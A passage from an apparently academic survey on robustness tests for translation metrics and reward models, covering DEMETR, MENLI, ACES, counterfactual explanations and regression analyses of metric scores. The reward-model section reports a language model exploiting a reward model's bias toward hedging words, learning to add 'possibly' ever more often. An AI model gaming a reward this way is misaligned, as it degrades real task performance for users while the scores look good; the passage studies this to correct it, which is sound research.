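Human penalties take time to collect. A quicker test checks only whether the damaged version scores lower than the original, so nobody has to decide how much lower it should score. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) built a large test of this kind, *DEMETR*, for translations into English. They chose 100 sentences from each of ten languages, translated them with Google Translate and repaired or replaced poor translations. They then applied 35 kinds of change, one at a time, and checked the results by hand. One change moves the opening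 of the Chinese consulate in Houston from 1979 to 1997.

The dataset has about 31,000 examples. A metric is right about an example if it scores the original translation higher than the damaged one, and a tie counts as a failure. Karpinska and colleagues tested 14 metrics, including these:

| Metric | Critical errors | Minor errors | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.3% | 72.5% | 78.7% |
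| BERTScore | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| BLEURT | 98.8% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| COMET | 96.2% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| COMET-QE (no reference) | 84.5% | 89.9% | 85.2% |

BLEU's failures are easy to understand. If a translation has "spelled" where the reference has "written", BLEU gives no credit for "spelled", so replacing it with an absurd word leaves the score unchanged, which counts as a failure.

COMET-QE fails in stranger ways. When the damaged version was a translation of some other sentence, COMET-QE scored the undamaged version higher only about half the time, no better than chance. It also scored the version without its final full stop higher in 88% of cases. Karpinska and colleagues describe its behaviour as difficult to explain.

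An accuracy of 98% shows that a score usually falls after an error, but not that it falls by a sensible amount. To compare metrics with different scales, Karpinska and colleagues divided each drop by the drop for an empty translation:

$$z = \frac{f(r, t) - f(r, t')}{f(r, t) - f(r, \text{empty})}$$

Here $r$ is the reference, $t$ the translation and $t'$ the damaged version. Most metrics do not accept an empty text, so a single full stop replaced it. If a translation scores 0.90, the damaged version 0.88 and the full stop 0.40, then $z$ is 0.02/0.50, or 0.04.

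For BERTScore, the average $z$ was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for a sentence entirely in lower case. It therefore penalized missing capitals more than seven times as heavily as a wrong number, although only the wrong number misinforms a reader. A metric can pass nearly every comparison in this test and still rank a translation with a false date above a correct one with careless typing. The ratio is only a rough guide because it depends on each metric's score for a full stop. The problem was not limited to BERTScore, since $z$ across the learned metrics ranged from 0.004 to 0.07 for a wrong number and from 0.09 to 0.72 for a word repeated four times.

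### Increasing the damage step by step

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, applied a similar test to translation, summarisation and open-ended writing. For translation, they took 1,000 German sentences that two people had each translated into English, used one person's translations as the references and damaged the other's. A metric failed if the damage did not lower its average score for the whole set. They designed ten tests of fluency and eight of consistency, and in most of them they increased the damage gradually to see whether the score kept falling.

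The metrics passed most of these tests, but versions of BERTScore, BARTScore, COMET and several others failed the truncation test, which removes words from the end of a text, on at least one dataset. BERTScore failed on news summaries because truncation lowered recall, as less of the reference had a match, but raised precision. In an invented example, if recall falls from 0.88 to 0.86 while precision rises from 0.88 to 0.90, F1 stays at about 0.88. He and colleagues suspect that precision rose because different summaries of the same article resemble each other more at the beginning than at the end, so the remaining text matched better on average. They recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 or giving more weight to recall.

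Every metric passed the truncation test on the single-sentence translations, where the two human translations were so similar that a missing ending was easy to detect. Whether BERTScore ignores truncation therefore depends on how closely the text resembles the reference.

Another test put the damage in different places. MAUVE compares a whole set of generated texts with a set of human ones, using a language model's representation of the last token in each text. He and colleagues replaced ten tokens per text with random ones and recorded the score for two underlying language models:

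| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

With GPT-2, the default model, MAUVE hardly reacted to nonsense unless it came at the end of the text. He et al. examined the attention weights and found that GPT-2 mostly attends to nearby tokens, while RoBERTa attends strongly to certain tokens wherever they are. This is a plausible reason for the difference, but they did not test whether changing the attention would change the score.

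Tests also showed that metrics based on a model's own probabilities favored text from the same model. When GPT-2 small was the metric, it gave the best average score to text from a fine-tuned GPT-2 small and lower scores to text from the two larger versions. When OPT was the metric, it ranked the three in order of size, with the largest first. In other tests, some metrics scored worthless text above human writing.

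BLEU passed all the translation tests by He and colleagues, yet it failed on more than a fifth of the examples in DEMETR. The two studies damaged the text in different ways, but how they counted failures probably matters too, because BLEU's average over 1,000 sentences can fall even if many individual scores stay the same. He and colleagues also point out that learned metrics agree with human ratings better than BLEU does, so passing these tests does not make a metric the better choice.

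### A faithful paraphrase and a damaged copy

In both DEMETR and the tests by He and colleagues, the two versions of a text are identical except for the damage. Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, made the comparison harder by giving the correct version different wording. Their test has three texts:

- The reference is "Bilateral trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year."
- The paraphrase has "one hundred billion dollars" in place of "$100 billion".
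- The damaged copy repeats the reference but changes the amount to $814 billion.

A good metric should score the paraphrase higher. But ten of the eleven words in the damaged copy match the reference, compared with ten of the thirteen in the paraphrase, so a metric that rewards shared words will score the damaged copy higher despite its wrong amount. In DEMETR, though, similarity to the reference usually helps the metric, because damage tends to make a translation less similar to the reference.

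Chen and Eger damaged text in twelve ways. Nine change the information, for example by altering a name, pronoun or number, and three affect only fluency. Their translation datasets had about 200 to 2,000 examples of each. Some paraphrases came from a human-checked collection, and others from translating the reference into German and back. The table compares their results for metrics that use a reference with those from DEMETR, and choosing at random would give 50%.

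| Metric | DEMETR: original above damaged version | Chen and Eger: paraphrase above damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| BERTScore | 98.1% | 65.3% |
| BLEURT | 98.1% | 74.8% |
| COMET | 94.8% | 67.4% |

The studies used different errors and in some cases different versions of a metric, so each gap is approximate. Still, all four metrics did much worse on the harder comparison, and BLEU scored the damaged copy higher about two-thirds of the time. The metrics did worst on wrong names, numbers and pronouns, where most standard metrics had accuracies of roughly 29% to 70%. Chen and Eger conclude that whether a metric looks robust can depend on which texts are compared.

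The harder test is like ordinary use in one respect, because people who use a metric to compare two systems have two translations with different wording. But a translation system does not see the reference, so it will rarely produce a near-perfect copy of it with one false number. The harder test therefore exaggerates how often a metric would fail in ordinary use. DEMETR mainly shows that the metric registers an error when nothing else changes.

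Chen and Eger also built metrics from models for natural language inference, which estimate whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If a translation and its reference each follow from the other, they should mean the same thing. These metrics were right about 92% of the time when the damage changed the information, but close to chance when it affected only fluency. In ordinary scoring of individual sentences, their correlation with human ratings was about 0.45, compared with 0.71 for BLEURT.

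Combining the two kinds of metric worked better than either alone. Combinations that gave the inference model a weight of 0.2 to 0.3 improved on the original metrics by an average of 14% to 16% in the robustness tests and 5% to 6% on ordinary benchmarks.

### Challenge sets at the WMT conference

The annual WMT competition for translation metrics has included tests of this kind since 2021. Its challenge sets pair a good translation with an incorrect one to measure how often a metric scores the good one higher. According to Karpinska and colleagues, the first sets included one with nine categories of error in Chinese-to-English translations and another based on a German-to-English linguistic test suite.

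In *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) created a much broader set for the following year. It covers 68 phenomena, from changes to single characters to errors that a metric can detect only with knowledge of the wider text or the world. They concentrated on accuracy errors because these can be dangerous in legal or medical translations. A follow-up, also called *ACES* (2023), reports that they entered the set again in 2023, which allowed a direct comparison between the two years' metrics.

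After testing the metrics submitted in 2022, Amrhein and colleagues recommended combining metrics with different strengths. They also recommended giving more weight to the source and less to words shared with the reference. The paraphrase test supports this second recommendation, since a metric that also checked the source could use the correct amount of trade given in it. Their third recommendation was to add language-specific information, because multilingual embeddings alone do not supply enough.

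### Changes that should make no difference

Most of these tests look for scores that fall too little. Some changes should leave the score where it is, and then any consistent movement is a fault. The social bias test by Sun and colleagues works this way. Take the neutral reference "The children are good at maths" and two candidates, "The boys are good at maths" and "The girls are good at maths". Each candidate adds a detail that the reference lacks, and neither is closer to it in meaning. A fair metric $m$ should therefore give

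$$m(\text{reference}, \text{boys}) = m(\text{reference}, \text{girls}).$$

The test requires a judgment only that the two sentences in a pair are equally good, not how good they are. Because the embeddings of any two words differ slightly, a metric counts as biased only if it consistently scores the stereotypical version higher over many pairs. Chen and Eger cite Sun and colleagues' study as showing that BERTScore encodes social biases, including gender bias.

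Gender bias in a metric can affect which system wins a comparison. If one translation system tends to write "he" and another "she" where the source leaves the gender open, a biased metric will favour one of them for a reason unrelated to quality.

### Reward models and equally good answers

Apart from those at WMT 2023, the metrics in all of these tests date from 2022 or earlier, so their accuracies are mainly of historical interest. More recent evidence shows that reward models can also give different scores to equally good answers, a fault that *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls oversensitivity. It resembles an LLM judge's response to an irrelevant date, except that here the answers themselves differ, in ways that do not affect their quality.

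One of their prompts is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Several answers are correct because the tournament has separate singles and doubles events. The reward model Skywork V1 gave these scores, among others:

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes, men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes, women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes, women's doubles | −8.2 |
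| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes, men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | yes, men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the same title as partners, but their scores differ by 6.5 points. Farah, who won with Cabal, scored lower than Sock, who did not win. The prompt doesn't ask for a more famous name, though a user might have a reason to prefer one.

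To measure the problem, Viswanathan and colleagues separate two abilities. Let $u$ be the true quality of an answer, $r$ its reward and $\epsilon$ the largest gap that still counts as a tie:

$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

$D$ is discriminative ability, the chance that a better answer gets a clearly higher reward. $\text{Spec}$ is specificity, the chance that two equally good answers get about the same reward. Benchmarks for reward models have mostly measured $D$.

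The two can differ greatly even when errors in the reward are small. Suppose that true quality comes in whole steps and that the reward adds random noise of up to half a step either way. The noise can never lift a worse answer above a better one. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, if the noise is uniform and the two answers in the first formula are one step apart,

$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \text{Spec}(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2 - \epsilon),$$

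with $\epsilon$ measured in steps. For a tolerance of 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% but specificity is only 19%. A wider tolerance treats more equal answers as ties but also hides some real differences. At two-thirds of a step, which gives the best average of the two, the values are 78% and 89%.

They tested four reward models from 2024 and 2025 on a subset of the RewardBench 2 benchmark in which prompts can have several correct answers. Two rewards counted as equal if they differed by at most a tenth of the prompt's normalised spread.

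| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

All four separated correct answers from wrong ones very well, but they gave clearly different rewards to more than half of the pairs that should have tied. The specificity figures may be somewhat too pessimistic, because the calculation also treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad. An answer naming a losing Wimbledon finalist could reasonably score higher than one naming a footballer.

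Part of the cause may be how reward models are trained. For any single pair, the usual training loss keeps falling as the reward for the preferred answer rises further above the reward for the rejected one. Two equally good answers get equal rewards only if the preferences between them cancel out. If annotators consistently prefer a certain style, the model learns that style as a sign of quality.

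A language model can then exploit the difference. Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on preference pairs, most of which favoured following instructions, while 10% or 20% favoured words such as "possibly" and "maybe". With the 20% mixture, the language model learned to hedge far too much and became worse at the task. When asked to solve a riddle, it answered that the solution was a casino, "possibly a nightclub", and it added "possibly" more often as training went on.

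Their remedy is to give similar rewards the same value. To estimate the noise, they score each answer several times with small parts of the reward model randomly switched off, then group answers whose rewards are probably close. For GRM, this raised specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. Skywork V1 lost only about two percentage points of discriminative ability, but its specificity rose only to 53%. When they used the grouped rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B on instructions and mathematics, 10 of 24 comparisons improved by more than one standard deviation and none became significantly worse. The training experiments used only this small model, so the benefit for larger models is uncertain.

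### Searching for failures automatically

Writing templates by hand limits a test to faults that someone has already thought of. In their 2022 survey, Leiter and colleagues tried to find failures automatically. They used existing programs that replace a few words in a text until a model's output changes. They started with 440 German–English translations that every metric in the experiment placed in the top third of its scores. The programs then searched for small changes that would move a translation into the bottom third.

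Two of the three programs succeeded often, especially against metrics trained on human ratings. Leiter and colleagues had three team members examine 240 of the successful cases and mark whether the altered translation was as adequate as the original, worse or much worse. On average, they judged that only about 9% had kept the meaning, so the high success rates alone are weak evidence that the metrics are fragile.

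One acceptable change replaced "a huge step" with "a massive step", so a sharp drop in the metric's score would be an error. Another replaced "It is simply too early for that" with "It is simply too after for that", which makes no sense, so the lower score was correct. Most of the apparent failures were of this second kind.

The programs come from research on classifiers, where a valid test must preserve the correct label. For a sentiment classifier, changing "Bill is rich" to "Tom is rich" preserves the label because both sentences express the same sentiment. If the classifier's output changes, it has made an error. For a translation metric, the correct label is how well the translation conveys the source. If the source sentence is about Bill, the version with "Tom" is a bad translation and deserves a lower score. A change to a good translation therefore preserves the label only if it preserves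 the meaning.

The 9% is a rough figure, since the three annotators had no written guidelines. They agreed reasonably well on whether the meaning had changed (kappa 0.64), but much less on how badly. The cases also came from the tenth of the results that a similarity model rated best and the tenth it rated worst, so they were not a random sample. Even when a score should drop, it can drop too far. In one case, "After the dissolution of the band" became "into the dissolution of the band", a small grammatical error that may not justify a fall from the top third to the bottom third.

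The third program set stricter limits on the replacements, requiring closer similarity and checking the grammar. It produced better cases but succeeded much less often. Leiter and colleagues conclude that the programs they tried are unsuitable for finding faults in metrics, and that carefully designed checklists or paraphrases are more likely to expose real weaknesses.

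## Whether a robustness test explains the metric

Suppose a developer runs a checklist and finds that a metric often overlooks an added "not". Researchers disagree about whether this finding explains the metric or only grades it. In their 2024 survey, Leiter and colleagues count it as an explanation. Their reasoning comes down to three premises:

1. An explanation makes a metric's decision process or its output clearer to a certain audience.
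2. A robustness test usually infers a property that describes the metric in general, and knowing this property helps some people understand the metric's behaviour.
3. Explaining general properties of a metric is model understanding.

It follows that a robustness test yields an explanation, and that it explains the metric as a whole.

The third premise depends on the broad definition of model understanding and would fail under the strict one by Guidotti and colleagues. Gehrmann and colleagues' definition is less of an obstacle, because their 2019 paper includes in model understanding both tests of hypotheses about global patterns and counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the output.

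The first premise concerns the decision process and the output, but the second concerns behaviour, so there is a small gap between them. A failure rate for negations describes a pattern of scores over many inputs, not the process behind a score or any single score. The argument works only if "output" can also mean that pattern, which is a reasonable reading.

The definition may also be too broad. COMET's correlation with human ratings is a general fact about COMET and useful to know, but hardly anyone would call it an explanation. The requirement that the property must *steer* the metric's decisions can exclude it, because the correlation doesn't connect the score to anything in the text. A negation test does, by showing how the score responds to one particular feature.

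### Robustness and explainability as separate properties

Leiter and colleagues acknowledge that others define explainability, robustness and fairness as exclusive properties, citing *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2020), which describes a system for auditing classifiers. A table in the 2019 preprint by Sharma and colleagues has a column for each property, and one method for attacking image classifiers has a tick for robustness but none for explainability.

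The properties do differ. BLEU is nearly interpretable but did badly in Chen and Eger's tests. A metric could also pass every known test without anybody understanding how it works. But the argument only requires that measuring robustness can help people understand a metric, and *CERTIFAI* is a good example of how one set of results can serve several purposes. For an input $x$ and a classifier $f$, the system searches for the closest input that gets a different output:

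$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\ d(x, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c) \neq f(x)$$

Here $d$ measures distance. If $x$ is a rejected loan application, $c^*$ might show that the bank's model would have approved it with $5,000 more income and a credit score 30 points higher. This explains one decision. The average distance over many inputs is the robustness score, because a model is harder to fool if it takes a larger change in the input to alter its output. The average for a group, such as women, is a fairness measure that Sharma and colleagues call burden.

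### Counterfactuals and failures

The same search can produce adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in adversarial attacks. Sharma and colleagues wrote in their preprint that a counterfactual close to the input "is therefore an adversarial example". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent.

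Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the two are nevertheless different. Only an adversarial example has to be misclassified. If a program never misreads handwritten digits, someone can still alter a picture of a 3 until the program reads it as a 9. The altered picture is a counterfactual that helps to explain how the program tells the digits apart, but it isn't an adversarial example, because it now shows a 9 and the program has read it correctly.

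A robustness test therefore shows both how a metric's score responds to a change in the text and whether that response matches human judgment. In the invented rain forecast example, adding "not" lowered the metric's score by 0.05, while people thought it should fall by 0.8. The drop of 0.05 describes the metric's behavior by itself, and the human figure is needed only to conclude that the metric failed. A test that the metric passes is just as informative about what the score responds to.

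Templates also differ from a counterfactual search in that they fix the change and record the outcome, while the search fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that produces it. Freiesleben stresses that counterfactuals must be as close as possible to the original, since otherwise an irrelevant difference can look like a cause. For example, if a rejected applicant is shown an accepted alternative with a higher salary and a different gender, they may blame gender even if only salary mattered. Templates carry a similar risk, because adding "not" also makes a translation one word longer, and the added length could lower the score. A careful tester would therefore add a word that keeps the meaning to another copy and compare the two drops in score.

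The change must also mean something to the person who receives the explanation, as in "Your income was £30,000, and £45,000 would have been enough." Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent and attribute the apparent difference to meaning. They describe research in which changing a single pixel was often enough to make an image classifier fail. The change was small and easy to see, but it didn't help people understand the decision.

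Freiesleben objects that attacks can use meaningful features too. For example, a loan applicant might get approved by claiming to have two more pets. This is a good objection to defining the difference by meaning, but it doesn't weaken the case for robustness tests. Learning that a bank's model uses the number of pets explains something about the model and gives people a reason to distrust it. Learning that a metric ignores negations is informative in the same way, but a list of odd word substitutions found by a search program may need further analysis before it explains anything.

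### What a metric does and why it does it

The 2022 version of the survey by Leiter and colleagues defined a global explanation as one that explains a model's "working mechanism". It questioned whether tests of behaviour produce explanations, but it also questioned this for studies of individual neurons, so its doubt was not specific to black-box methods. The survey said that all these analyses give useful global insights. It also accepted substitute models as global explanations, although these only imitate another model's behaviour.

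A more serious objection is that a test shows what a metric does but not why. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) sets out the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between phenomenal models, which describe and predict, and explanatory models, which also describe the underlying mechanism to some extent. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy predicted the motions of the planets but did not give their physical causes. A table of failure rates can likewise predict a metric's errors without explaining what causes them.

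Not every account of explanation requires a mechanism. *What is Interpretability?* argues that four familiar accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks as they would to any other phenomenon. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast the mechanistic kind with explanations that appeal to general laws and with those that appeal to statistical relevance. On the statistical account, $X$ explains $Y$ if

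$$P(Y \mid X) \neq P(Y).$$

Their example is that hot weather explains ice cream sales. They note that shark attacks would also qualify as an explanation, because attacks correlate with sales too. A well-controlled robustness test is better evidence than such a correlation. The tester changes one thing in the text and scores it again. If the metric always gives the same text the same score, the edit must have caused any change in the score. The result is causal, but it leaves out every step between the text and the score.

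Those missing steps matter to a developer because two metrics could miss the same negations for different reasons. The first might give a sentence and its negation almost the same embedding, so the difference is lost early. The second might give them clearly different embeddings, but its final layers don't use the difference. Retraining the final layers might repair the second metric but would probably do little for the first. If the two metrics returned identical scores on the whole test, the developer would have to study their internal workings to learn which repair to try.

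Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. A failure rate has no steps to compare with the model's, so it can't be explanatorily faithful. Leiter and colleagues wrote in 2024 that robustness tests are faithful to some degree in the domains tested. They must have meant something like behavioural faithfulness, which is weaker than their own definition. The 2022 version of their paper mentions a looser sense, which requires only that a model behave as the explanation says.

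How much the missing mechanism matters depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation is relative to what a person wants to do with it. Someone choosing a metric for contracts needs to know whether adding or removing "not" changes the score, and a test can show this without revealing the cause. According to *What is Interpretability?*, the philosopher Andrés Páez argues that people can understand opaque systems without traditional explanations. On that view, a robustness test could provide model understanding even if, without a mechanism, it doesn't count as an explanation.

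### From one negation to a failure rate

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that approximate explanations can justify scientific conclusions when researchers define the explanations' limits carefully and check their reliability empirically. For a robustness test, defining these limits and checking reliability is largely statistical work.

Suppose a negation should lower a metric's score by at least 0.1, and any smaller drop counts as a failure. The metric gives 0.95 to "It will rain on Monday" and 0.94 to "It will not rain on Monday". This pair helps to explain one decision: the false forecast scored well because adding "not" lowered the score by only 0.01. It also disproves the claim that the metric always penalises negations by at least 0.1. But it is weak evidence of how often the metric fails. If the metric fails on only 5% of negations, a randomly chosen one could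 still show a failure, and a developer who searches for a failure will probably find one.

Now suppose the developer draws 100 sentences at random from a large collection of news translations, negates each one and counts 38 failures. The observed rate is $\hat{p} = 0.38$ with $n = 100$. A standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, uses $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.384 \pm 0.093$$

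The metric therefore fails on roughly 29% to 48% of sentences like these, which is a claim about the metric rather than about any one score. With 380 failures among 1,000 sentences, the range would narrow to about 35% to 41%.

The interval accounts only for chance in which sentences were drawn from that collection. It doesn't cover contracts or medical leaflets, and a larger sample of news wouldn't change that. Nor does a rate for "not" apply to "never" or "without". The calculation also assumes that the sentences are independent. Sentences from the same article are often related, so ten from each of ten articles would usually give a less certain result than one from each of 100 articles. Leiter and colleagues recommend testing each property on a large, general sample. The size makes the estimate more precise, and the generality widens the range of texts it applies to.

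A rate of 38% still doesn't let a reader predict whether the metric will miss the next negation. Breaking the result down may help. If the metric missed the negation in 30 of the 50 longer sentences but only 8 of the 50 shorter ones, sentence length would be a useful predictor. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to this kind of compression, in which a short description can predict new data. The developer should then check the pattern on new sentences, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing 100 results will find a difference by chance.

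### One score or a profile

Leiter and colleagues accept that a single robustness score can explain whether a metric is robust, but add that separate scores for different properties give more detail. The robustness score in Sharma and colleagues' *CERTIFAI* illustrates the limits of a single number. For images, the paper defines distance as 1 divided by a similarity measure that reaches 1 for identical pictures. On 5,000 images, the classifier Inception-v3 scored 1.17 (95% interval 1.09 to 1.25) and ResNet-50 scored 1.06 (1.05 to 1.08). Inception-v3 was harder to fool by this measure, but the scores don't show what kinds of change fool either model.

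For text metrics, a single score can hide opposite weaknesses. These invented results show the number of failures in 100 examples of each error:

| Error | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Added negation | 38 | 8 |
| Wrong number | 30 | 10 |
| Missing ending | 6 | 32 |
| Misspelling | 6 | 30 |
| All 400 examples | 80 (20%) | 80 (20%) |

The overall rates are the same, but only metric B would be a sensible choice for checking dosages in medical leaflets. The overall rate also depends on the mix of examples, so it can change even when the metric does not. If the test had three times as many negations and wrong numbers, and the failure rate for each type of error stayed the same, metric A would fail on 27% of the examples and metric B on 14.5%.

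However, a profile needs more data than an overall rate. The overall rate of 20% has an interval of about 16% to 24%, much narrower than the interval for metric A's negations, because it uses four times as many examples. Long profiles also produce more false alarms. In a test with 35 kinds of change, as in DEMETR, one or two of the 95% intervals can be expected to miss the true rate by chance. A surprising weakness in one row therefore needs a second test before a developer redesigns the metric.

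### Errors that nobody thought to test

Leiter and colleagues list the need to define error types in advance as a drawback of these tests. A metric could pass the tests for all 35 kinds of change and still fail on sarcasm. This limits what someone can conclude from a pass, but a failure is just as informative. If a metric overlooks 38% of negations in a fair sample, that remains true whatever other faults it has. People's explanations to each other are selective too. Browne and Swift cite a review in which Tim Miller found that people rarely, if ever, give the complete cause of an event.

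Passing a robustness test is weaker evidence than failing one, even about the error being tested. A metric that misses 3% of negations has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 100 randomly chosen ones, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$.

Automatic searches could find errors that nobody had anticipated, but Leiter and colleagues' attempt mostly produced changes that deserved a lower score. Researchers who can access the metric's internals still rely on assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's internal activity into separate concepts. Their users assume that only a few concepts are active at a time and that the model represents each one linearly. If a metric's handling of negation doesn't fit these assumptions, this method could miss it too.

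## Statistical estimates of what a metric responds to

Regression estimates how much each difference between texts contributes to a metric's score. It uses unaltered texts, which differ in many respects at once, whereas a robustness test changes a text in one respect and scores it again. A researcher can also estimate the causal effect of a single attribute, such as length, by having a language model rewrite the texts to change that attribute. Regression and rewriting both need only the metric's inputs and outputs.

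### The score as a weighted sum

Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, modelled the score $m(x, y)$ that a metric gives to a translation $y$ and a reference $x$ as a weighted sum of four similarities:

$$m(x, y) = \alpha \cdot \text{sem}(x, y) + \beta \cdot \text{syn}(x, y) + \gamma \cdot \text{lex}(x, y) + \delta \cdot \text{morph}(x, y) + \epsilon$$

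Linear regression finds the weights that leave the smallest squared errors $\epsilon$. The similarities are as follows:

- Semantic similarity is the rating that people gave the pair.
- Syntactic similarity compares the grammatical trees of the two sentences and ignores the words. If it takes two edits to turn the tree of a six-word sentence into that of a four-word sentence, the similarity is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.
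- Lexical similarity is BLEU with single words only, so word order doesn't matter.
- Morphological similarity compares averaged word vectors, which Kaster and colleagues adjusted to bring words with the same grammatical form closer together. They acknowledge that these vectors also capture other things.

They rescaled every variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.6 therefore means that the score rises by 0.6 standard deviations when that similarity rises by one and the others stay the same. To measure the fit, they compared the actual scores $s_i$ with the predicted scores $\hat{s}_i$ and the average score $\bar{s}$:

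$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \hat{s}_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

The result is 1 if the weighted sum reproduces every score and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. These are some of the results for translations into English from the WMT tasks of 2015 to 2017:

| Metric | Semantic | Syntactic | Lexical | Morphological | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoverScore | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.64 | −0.06 | 0.76 |
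| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| BLEURT | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| SBERT | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

BERTScore and MoverScore, which match individual words, weight shared words more than twice as heavily as meaning, even though they were designed to reduce BLEU's dependence on identical words. BLEURT, which was trained on human ratings, and SBERT, which compares one vector per sentence, weight meaning more heavily.

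Kaster and colleagues tested nine metrics. R² ranged from 0.42 to 0.76 on the translations and from 0.55 to 0.91 on a second dataset of English sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. They attribute the 0.91 to overfitting, because that metric was trained on the second dataset.

### A test of the lexical weight

If a metric depends heavily on shared words, a sentence with the right words in the wrong places should fool it. To check this, Kaster and colleagues compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a copy in which they had shuffled the nouns:

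- The original is "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California".
- The paraphrase, without its last two words, is "A 13-year-old is injured by a shark while diving for lobsters".
- The shuffled copy is "Shark injures 13-year-old on dive lobster in California".

Across 1,452 such sets, the average word overlap with the original was 0.49 for the paraphrases and 0.99 for the shuffled copies. The metrics clearly preferred the shuffled copies. Some of these preferences are not serious errors. The copy about the shark, for example, is clumsy but still understandable.

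A second test used 100 sets in which the wrong sentence makes a false statement, for example by reversing which of two companies bought the other. The true paraphrases had almost as much word overlap with the original as the wrong sentences (0.84 against 0.94), and on average the metrics tended to score the paraphrases higher. BERTScore and MoverScore scored the wrong sentences higher relative to the paraphrases than SBERT did, as expected from their lexical weights. Word overlap therefore caused errors mainly when the paraphrase had much less of it than the wrong sentence, which agrees with Chen and Eger's results for damaged copies.

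### Missing and correlated variables

The regression worked less well for metrics that compare a translation directly with its source, with R² between 0.30 and 0.39 on Chinese–English translations. Kaster and colleagues suspected that these metrics give some sentences low scores even when the translation is good, because the embeddings of the two languages are poorly aligned. They therefore added a fifth variable, the same metric's score for the source and its Google translation.

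For XMoverScore, a version of MoverScore that needs no reference, adding the new variable raised R² from 0.39 to 0.68. The lexical weight fell from 0.40 to 0.18 and the semantic weight from 0.37 to 0.18. Anyone who had read the first weights as a description of XMoverScore would have overestimated both by a factor of about two. The better fit is partly circular, however, because the new variable is itself a score from XMoverScore.

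A variable can also be present but badly measured. Imagine a metric that responds only to meaning. Suppose that meaning has a correlation of 0.6 with word overlap, since good translations tend to share more words with the reference. With perfect human ratings of meaning, the regression would give overlap a weight of 0. But if half of the variation in the ratings is noise, their correlation with the metric falls to 0.71 and their correlation with overlap to 0.42. The weight of overlap is then

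$$\gamma = \frac{0.6 - 0.71 \times 0.42}{1 - 0.42^2} \approx 0.37.$$

The weight on lexical overlap partly reflects differences in meaning that the ratings missed. BLEURT's lexical weight of 0.30 could therefore arise even if BLEURT did not respond to shared words as such. Weights as high as 0.61 and 0.64 would require noisier ratings or a stronger correlation between overlap and meaning to arise this way, and the shuffled sentences provide separate evidence for them.

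The same difficulty affects claims about LLM judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that judges' scores rise with the length of a text. This association effectively disappears once the regression includes reference scores for text quality, because the longer texts were also better.

### Eighty-seven attributes

Later studies have added many more variables. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses features such as length, readability, formatting and sentiment to model the gap between human and LLM judgments. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, fitted regressions to the verdicts of 21 LLM judges, including recent ones such as Kimi K3, on 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge chose the better response and, in separate prompts, compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and empathy. The model for each judge is

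$$P(\text{judge prefers } A) \approx \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_k d_k\Big),$$

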